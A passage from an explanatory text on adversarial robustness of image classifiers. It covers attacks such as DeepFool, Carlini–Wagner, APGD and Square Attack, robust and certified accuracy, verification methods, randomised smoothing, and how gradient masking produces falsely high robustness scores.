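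The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a stronger set of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network and lowered its accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But on some other networks, standard PGD misses most of the errors because of its step size and loss.

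### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the nearest error. For a linear classifier with two classes, geometry gives the exact answer. If the sign of $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ decides the class, then the boundary between the classes is the set of points where $f$ is zero. The distance from $x$ to the boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it, are

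$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 5$, the distance is 1 and the perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8).

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it. It replaces $w$ with the gradient of $f$ at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, and repeats until the answer changes. With many classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the original class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps toward the closest rival. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

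DeepFool usually needs fewer than three rounds, although it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the Euclidean length of the image and took about a second each to compute. The search used by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds per image and produced slightly larger perturbations, averaging 2.4%.

DeepFool finds smaller perturbations than FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that they were about 25 times smaller on GoogLeNet when measured by the Euclidean norm, and about two to three times smaller on smaller networks when measured by the max norm. The GoogLeNet comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage because its sign step is poorly suited to the Euclidean norm and because it had to use one epsilon for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

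### Why the Carlini–Wagner attack uses logits

DeepFool stops at the first error it reaches. The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after its designers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, keeps trying to shorten the perturbation. It uses the network's logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. With $Z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $t$ for the wrong class that the attacker wants, the attack solves

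$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The difference inside $f$ is the strongest other class's lead over the target, which is positive until the attack succeeds. When $\kappa$ is zero, its usual value, $f$ becomes zero as soon as the target class takes the lead, and after that only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack search for a more confident error.

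The constant $c$ sets the weight given to causing an error relative to keeping the distance small. The smallest $c$ that produces an error usually gives a near-minimal perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tries 20 values of $c$ by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. It writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and searches over $w_i$, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping.

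These methods use logits because probabilities respond very unevenly to changes in the image. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If the target class's logit is 20 points below the highest, its probability is about two billionths, and closing the gap by a few points hardly changes it. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays flat for most of the way and then rises steeply near the boundary.

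No single value of $c$ works well for an objective based on the probability, because the gradient changes too much during the search. In the paper's measurements, it was about a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest error. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient grows, and the search then moves toward the target regardless of distance. The logit gap changes at a steadier rate, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

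The paper compared seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST attacks with randomly chosen targets. Three objectives that directly used probabilities found an adversarial example only 44 to 55% of the time. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, always found one, but at an average distance of 4.35 from the original image, compared with 3.47 for the logit objective. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) repeated the comparison on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when it used logits, but its success rates were 88.62% and 93.41% when it used probabilities or the cross-entropy loss.

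On Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack found errors at an average Euclidean distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Fixing the constant $c$ saves time by removing the binary search for its value (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

### Choosing a target

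PGD as described above accepts any wrong answer. DeepFool cannot be aimed at a particular class, but PGD can. The attacker uses the loss for the target class instead of the correct one and moves the input against its gradient, which makes the target more probable. Kurakin and colleagues did this because many untargeted errors on ImageNet are uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which can make it mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

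A specific target usually requires a larger perturbation. On Inception v3, the average distance was 0.32 for any wrong answer, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. Single-step FGSM succeeded on 2% of images when the targets were random ImageNet classes, even though the researchers tried many values of epsilon, while the iterative version succeeded on 99%.

Attacking an image several times, each time aiming for a different wrong class, often finds errors that an untargeted search misses, although each target is harder to reach. Croce and Hein attacked each image nine times, aiming at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, this almost always lowered accuracy further than an untargeted attack with five random starts. One network's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under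 the targeted one. This is probably because an untargeted search keeps moving toward the same wrong class, even when a different one is easier to reach. On MNIST, however, untargeted attacks usually did better.

### Automatic step sizes

PGD's results depend on the step size, which the user chooses. With steps of 0.1, the one-pixel search from the earlier example goes to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 forever. The loss at both points is 0.12, slightly below the maximum. With steps of 0.05, the search can reach the maximum at 0.25.

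Auto-PGD (APGD), designed by Croce and Hein, makes such adjustments automatically, so the user chooses only the total number of steps. It starts with a step size of twice epsilon, large enough to cross the whole region, and adds a little of the previous move to each new one. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

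Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks built to resist attack. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with mean accuracy under attack at 54.00% for APGD and 54.84% for the best single version of PGD.

### A loss that ignores scale

Changing the loss made more difference than controlling the step size. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes. Rounding may even make it exactly zero, and then a sign step doesn't move the pixel. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 can cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein found a published defence with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

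They therefore designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the correct class, $z_w$ for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is then

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Logits of 1,000, 700 and 400 give the same value. The loss is positive only when the network is wrong. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a similar measure, the correct class's lead over the next class, but that lead grows when the logits are scaled up.

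With APGD, the DLR loss reduced the mean accuracy of the 43 networks to 48.53%, about five points lower than the cross-entropy loss did. The difference can be much larger for individual networks. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.49% with the DLR loss.

### Staying close to the original image

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), improves on DeepFool's search for the nearest error by biasing the search toward the original image. Both attacks estimate the boundary at the current point. DeepFool then moves from that point to the estimated boundary, without considering the distance to the original image. FAB finds the point on the estimated boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original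 image, then moves to a weighted average of the two.

When FAB finds an error, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image and resumes the search from there. This lets it follow the boundary and look for closer places to cross it. Finally, it briefly searches the line between the best adversarial example and the original image for an even closer one.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect it. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class in each round, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. For large datasets, Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one class at a time.

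### Searching without gradients

All of these attacks fail if the gradients are useless. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients and needs only the class scores that the network returns. The max-norm version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value is epsilon above or below its original. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the colour values inside it to epsilon above or below their originals, with one random sign for each colour. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead shrinks.

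The squares get smaller as the search goes on. If the first ones each cover 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, they are about 7 pixels wide. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times after that. It always keeps nearly every pixel at the maximum allowed change, so it never uses queries on small changes. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of this kind.

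Square Attack has much less information about the network than an attack with full access, and on CIFAR-10 it is usually somewhat weaker. On MNIST, however, Croce and Hein found that it did better than APGD and FAB on eight of nine networks and tied on the ninth. On one CIFAR-10 network they tested, FAB found no errors beyond the network's ordinary mistakes, but Square Attack lowered accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

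### What the searches cost

Running the network takes most of the computation in an attack. A forward pass computes the class scores, and computing a gradient also requires a backward pass. The table lists typical figures for one image.

| Attack | What it looks for | Access needed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Highest loss within a budget | Weights | 1 gradient |
| Basic iterative method | Highest loss within a budget | Weights | 10 to 20 gradients |
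| PGD | Highest loss within a budget | Weights | 7 to 100 gradients per start |
| APGD | Highest loss within a budget | Weights | 100 gradients per start or target |
| DeepFool | Nearest error | Weights | Under 3 rounds, with one gradient per class in each |
| Carlini–Wagner | Nearest error | Weights | Up to 200,000 gradients |
| FAB, targeted | Nearest error | Weights | 100 gradients and 200 forward passes per target |
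| Square Attack | Any error within a budget | Class scores | No gradients, 5,000 to 10,000 queries |

The computing time adds up over thousands of test images. AutoAttack, a standard test that combines APGD with both losses, FAB and Square Attack, took 114.6 hours on a single graphics processor to test one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation, the Constraint Relaxation (CR) attack.

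The CR attack begins with PGD, then targets the most probable wrong classes in turn, in cycles of 30 steps. For the first third of each cycle, it lets the perturbation slightly exceed the budget, which may help it escape a local maximum. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the true budget and tests that copy, so an oversized perturbation never counts as a success. After a restart, it continues only with images on which the previous attempt came close.

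Pan and colleagues measured the average cost per image on one robust CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| APGD, DLR loss | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| CR attack | 67.55% | 104 | 62 |

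Across 105 networks, the CR attack needed on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and it found more errors on 95 of them. The extra errors were few. Out of 10,000 images, it fooled the network in the table on 18 that AutoAttack had missed. The relaxed budget seems to contribute little. When Pan and colleagues removed only that component, accuracy under attack on the strongest CIFAR-10 network rose from 73.59% to 73.71%. Most of the reduction in passes probably comes from stopping as soon as an image fools the network and giving up early on images that are far from doing so.

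## What does robust accuracy measure that test accuracy does not?

An attack looks for errors around one image at a time. To estimate a network's robust accuracy, testers run the attack on every image in a test set and calculate the share that the network still classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the ordinary test score, computed on the same images without changes.

### Two averages

Write $f(x)$ for the network's answer on image $x$ and $y$ for the correct label. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images from the same source as the test set. The two error rates are

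$$\text{clean error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big], \qquad \text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big].$$

Test accuracy is the fraction of images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the fraction that it classifies correctly under every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$, so an image counts as an error if even one of these perturbations leads to a wrong answer. The unaltered image is always within the budget, so robust accuracy can't exceed test accuracy.

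Robust accuracy takes the worst case for each image before averaging over images, which affects how testers should combine attacks. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 80. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the network classifies only 20 images correctly under both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image, which gives 20%.

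RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, shows how far the two accuracies can differ. Its reference network, trained in the ordinary way, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is 0.0% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range, because AutoAttack finds an error that close to practically every image the network classifies correctly. The top-ranked network has a slightly lower clean accuracy, 93.68%, but a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

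Robust accuracy also depends on how accurate the classifier is on unperturbed images. No perturbation can change the output of a program that answers "cat" to every image, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%, because one test image in ten shows a cat.

### Why measure the worst case?

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons. The first is security, since people may profit from making a malware detector or an ad blocker fail. The second is to find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search may find the failure directly. The third is to track progress toward human abilities. Networks do about as well as people on many image tasks, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that they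 reach their answers differently. (People who see an image only briefly are vulnerable to some adversarial examples too.)

If no perturbation within the budget causes an error, random disturbances within the budget can't cause one either. But if some perturbation does, robust accuracy doesn't measure how likely it is to occur by chance, so a robust accuracy of 0% doesn't predict how often the network will fail in ordinary use.

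### Distances, curves and confidence

Robust accuracy at one budget reduces each image to a yes or a no. An attack that looks for the nearest error, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, estimates a distance for each image instead:

$$d(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

If the network misclassifies the original image, the distance $d(x)$ is zero. Testers often report the mean or median distance, but the full list gives the robust accuracy at every budget, because robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x)$ greater than $\epsilon$. The resulting curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows.

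Suppose five images are at distances of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 12 from the nearest input that the network misclassifies, in steps of 1/255. The network already misclassifies the image at distance 0, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 4 steps and 20% at a budget of 8. The median distance is 3 steps. The mean is 4.6 steps, which is also the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget.

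With a max-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured robust accuracy is still high at that budget, the attack is faulty.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) describes the same idea as the set of all inputs that have an error within the budget, which grows as the budget increases. The curve shows the size of this set but not how it is arranged.

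Researchers can also use attacks to measure how confident the network is in its wrong answers. This shows whether rejecting low-confidence answers would help, as it would have for the RBF network described earlier but not for the maxout network. The measured confidence depends heavily on the attack. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the right and wrong classes have almost equal probabilities, so the network's confidence is rarely much above 50%. PGD keeps raising the loss after it finds an error, so it usually ends at an error the network is more confident in. Confidence figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same attack.

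### Bounds from above and below

Attacks can miss perturbations that would cause errors, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower this bound. RobustBench lists one network with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after more restarts.

A certificate gives a bound from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Some robust images may lack a proof because the method isn't powerful enough, so on any test set

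$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks to be easy to certify. For one of these networks, listed on RobustBench, the two bounds nearly meet. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. Future attacks, however strong, cannot lower its score on this test set below 32.24%. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the ordinary network.

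### Exact verification and interval bounds

An exact verifier, given enough time, either proves that there is no error within the budget or finds one. A ReLU network is linear, and easy to check, once the verifier fixes which units are on. But if 30 units could be on or off, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Many verifiers therefore start with a rough bound that covers all the combinations at once. If the bound is inconclusive, they choose a unit, split the problem into the cases where it is on and where it is off, and compute a bound for each. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of units.

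The simplest rough bound is interval bound propagation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, and each of its inputs lies within a distance $r$ of a central value $c$. Its outputs then lie within

$$Wc + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. ReLU units simply replace negative limits with zero. The method certifies an image if the correct class's score is sure to stay above every other class's score.

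For example, take an image with a single pixel of value 0.5 and a budget of 0.1. One unit computes $2x$, another computes $x$, and the correct class's lead is the first minus the second. The first unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so the lead is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the method certifies the image. With a budget of 0.2, the ranges are 0.6 to 1.4 and 0.3 to 0.7, and the lower limit on the lead is −0.1. The method can no longer certify the image, even though the lead always equals $x$ and never falls below 0.3, because it combines the first unit's smallest value with the second unit's largest, and these can't occur together.

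How much the choice of verifier affects certified accuracy depends on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with interval bounds and then tested it with three verifiers at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the digits. CROWN, which encloses each unit's response between straight lines and usually gives tighter bounds, certified 34.74%, and a third method 2.23%. All three sets of proofs are valid, so a low certified accuracy may reflect the verifier rather than the network.

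### Randomised smoothing

Those methods need the network's weights and have to handle every type of layer in it, whereas randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works on networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier $g$ from a network $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it and returns the class that $f$ predicts most often.

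Suppose $f$ gives the top class to noisy copies with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the values below it. The other classes together have at most $1-p_A$, and setting $p_B = 1-p_A$ simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A$ at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

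The proof uses the worst network that fits the known probabilities, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. If an attacker moves the image a distance $d$ toward that boundary, the probability of the top class falls from 0.9 to $\Phi(1.28 - d/0.5)$. The top class keeps its majority until $d$ reaches 0.64, where its probability is one half. Without knowing more about the network, nobody can prove a larger radius.

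In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a conservative lower bound on $p_A$, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The certificate applies only to $g$, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use that slower classifier instead of the original network.

### What certificates cost

Exact verification is still slow, even for small networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of six networks trained to be certifiable. A leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, using almost 35 days of computing on those checks alone. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 35.49%, only slightly above the 33.06%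 that Zhang and colleagues reached in 2019. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and its verifiers check them at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Lipschitz bounds guaranteed almost nothing for AlexNet, but they now work for much larger networks if designers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. Certifying a prediction then takes one forward pass. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion weights in which no layer stretches distances. On ImageNet, their largest had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

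| Certificate | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 57.19% | 35.49% | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| Lipschitz bound | ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 forward pass |
| Randomised smoothing | ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | 57% | 37% | About 100,000 forward passes |

The smoothing figures are from Cohen and colleagues, who needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. More recent tests use fewer copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 forward passes per image and certified 70.06% of predictions at a radius of 0.14. The paper then replaced the certificate with a test that needs one pass, plus 50 to choose the label. 56.11% of predictions passed, but the guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of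 future inputs will pass the test even though an attacker has changed the answer, with no guarantee for any particular image.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) extended Lipschitz certificates to cover rounding. The share of certified inputs fell slightly for five of the six networks, but by 27.2 percentage points for the sixth, a CIFAR-10 network.

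### How precise is the score?

A certificate covers only the images that the verifier checked, and an attack tests only the images it starts from. The score for all images from the same source is therefore an estimate. If the true share is $p$ and there are $N$ test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

An accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points when measured on 10,000 images and 1.4 points when measured on 1,000. Roughly 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 70% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 67% to 73%. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, so their result of 49% at radius 0.5 has a standard error of 2.2 points.

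For the network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, the standard error is about 0.47 points, slightly more than the 0.40-point gap between the bounds. Testing the network on new images would reduce the uncertainty more than improving the attack would.

Comparisons between two networks can be more precise if both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose there are 300 such images out of 10,000, and one network leads by 60. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

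### What the norm and budget assume

A tester who chooses a norm and a budget assumes that no change within that budget alters the correct label. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST digits with max-norm noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

The norm also determines how an attacker can distribute the change. A Euclidean budget of 1 allows changing one pixel value by 255 steps, ten values by 80 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Neither this norm nor the max norm suits malware, where an attacker can change as much of the file as they like, as long as the malware still works.

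Robust accuracy doesn't cover changes outside the budget, even harmless-looking ones such as a small rotation. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that robustness within a norm doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they argue that a network that fails the norm test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is less convincing when the attacker can't set pixel values directly, for example when the network's input comes from a camera.

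The budget can change which network looks more robust. Hu and colleagues compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three budgets, given as Euclidean radii. Their network, which has 256 million weights, had 73.2% at 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. An older network called AOL Large had 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0%, so it was behind at the two smaller radii and ahead at the largest.

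## When is a good robustness score false?

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes it is far too high. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to errors that still exist. A network with a true robust accuracy of zero may then score 50% or more, and readers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

### How gradients stop being useful

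Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to a network. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output. The input gradient is therefore zero, which gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the image. But changing the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 raises the rounded value to 0.6, so an attacker can influence the network almost as much as before.

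*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can produce a falsely good robustness score, and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some operation jumps, as rounding does, or because the calculation is numerically unstable. Against these, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If the step $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can simply ignore it on the way back:

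$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well works much worse, because the attack then targets a different model.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices $t$, a method called expectation over transformation:

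$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

A defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input amounts to an extremely deep network, so its gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through this loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

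Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences were robust against an attacker with full access, but none proved it. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, using only perturbations that the designers had allowed. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples, and the team did not refute their claims.

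| Defence | Data | What blocks the gradient | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under a suited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | Very deep computation | 46% | 9% |

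Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear, and they built a special attack for the encoded values, which they used for both training and testing. The network was 80% accurate under this attack, but adversarial examples computed on a different network without the encoding reduced its accuracy to 67%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%, so training against the weak attack had left the network less robust than it would have been without the encoding.

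The paper that proposed random resizing as a defense dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of the choices turned out to be enough to break the defense.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed results that suggest masking. Each would be very surprising if the attack were working properly:

- **One step finds more errors than many steps.** An iterative attack should improve on a single step, so it has probably got stuck.
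- **A search without gradients finds more errors than one with them.** An attacker with the weights has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Examples from another network work better than direct ones.** The same reasoning applies, since an attacker with full access could have used those examples too.
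- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** Random directions are a very inefficient way to look for errors, so a working gradient attack should have found them first.
- **A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.
- **Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.** The attacker could replace the whole picture with one of something else.

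*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a clear case in networks that read marks on scanned ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could set each pixel to any value from 0 to 255. Single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to zero in one of these tests, but none of the iterative attacks did. The researchers attributed this to the cross-entropy loss and then refined APGD, an attack that adjusts its step size automatically.

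Designers still use the 2018 list to check their own defences, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). But a defence can pass every check and still be masking its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged. Watching the attack as it runs may not show whether gradients are masked either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each of several small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy showed similar rises in loss and similar alignment between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better.

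### A score that needs no attack

CLEVER, a robustness score published in 2018, does not rely on attacks, which can fail. It estimates the distance from an image to the nearest error by computing gradients at many random points around the image. It uses the steepest gradient to estimate a Lipschitz constant for that neighbourhood alone. For a given lead of the correct class, a smaller constant means that the nearest error should be further away.

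Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and built a counterexample. Take a vulnerable network and put a staircase function in front of it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c} .$$

With $c = 255$, the staircase function rounds each pixel up to the next level that an image file can store, so it barely affects what the network does. But the function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero. CLEVER treats the network as a constant function and rates it as highly robust.

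CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's assumptions, but random samples almost never land on a ramp. If ramps make up a billionth of each pixel's range, 1,000 random samples of a 784-pixel image have less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting one. Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause a similar failure by rounding very small gradients to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

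*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses logits, which avoids some rounding problems, and that sampling many points helps it find points outside small regions where the gradient is misleading. The paper conceded that layers like the staircase remained a concern. A certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every point within the budget rather than a sample.

### Attacks built for one defence

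After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that researchers tested almost no defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although most had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers.

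Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. Some defences were so complicated that their designers attacked them with equally complicated methods, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two components that the defence depended on. One defence ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. On a computer, this step made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

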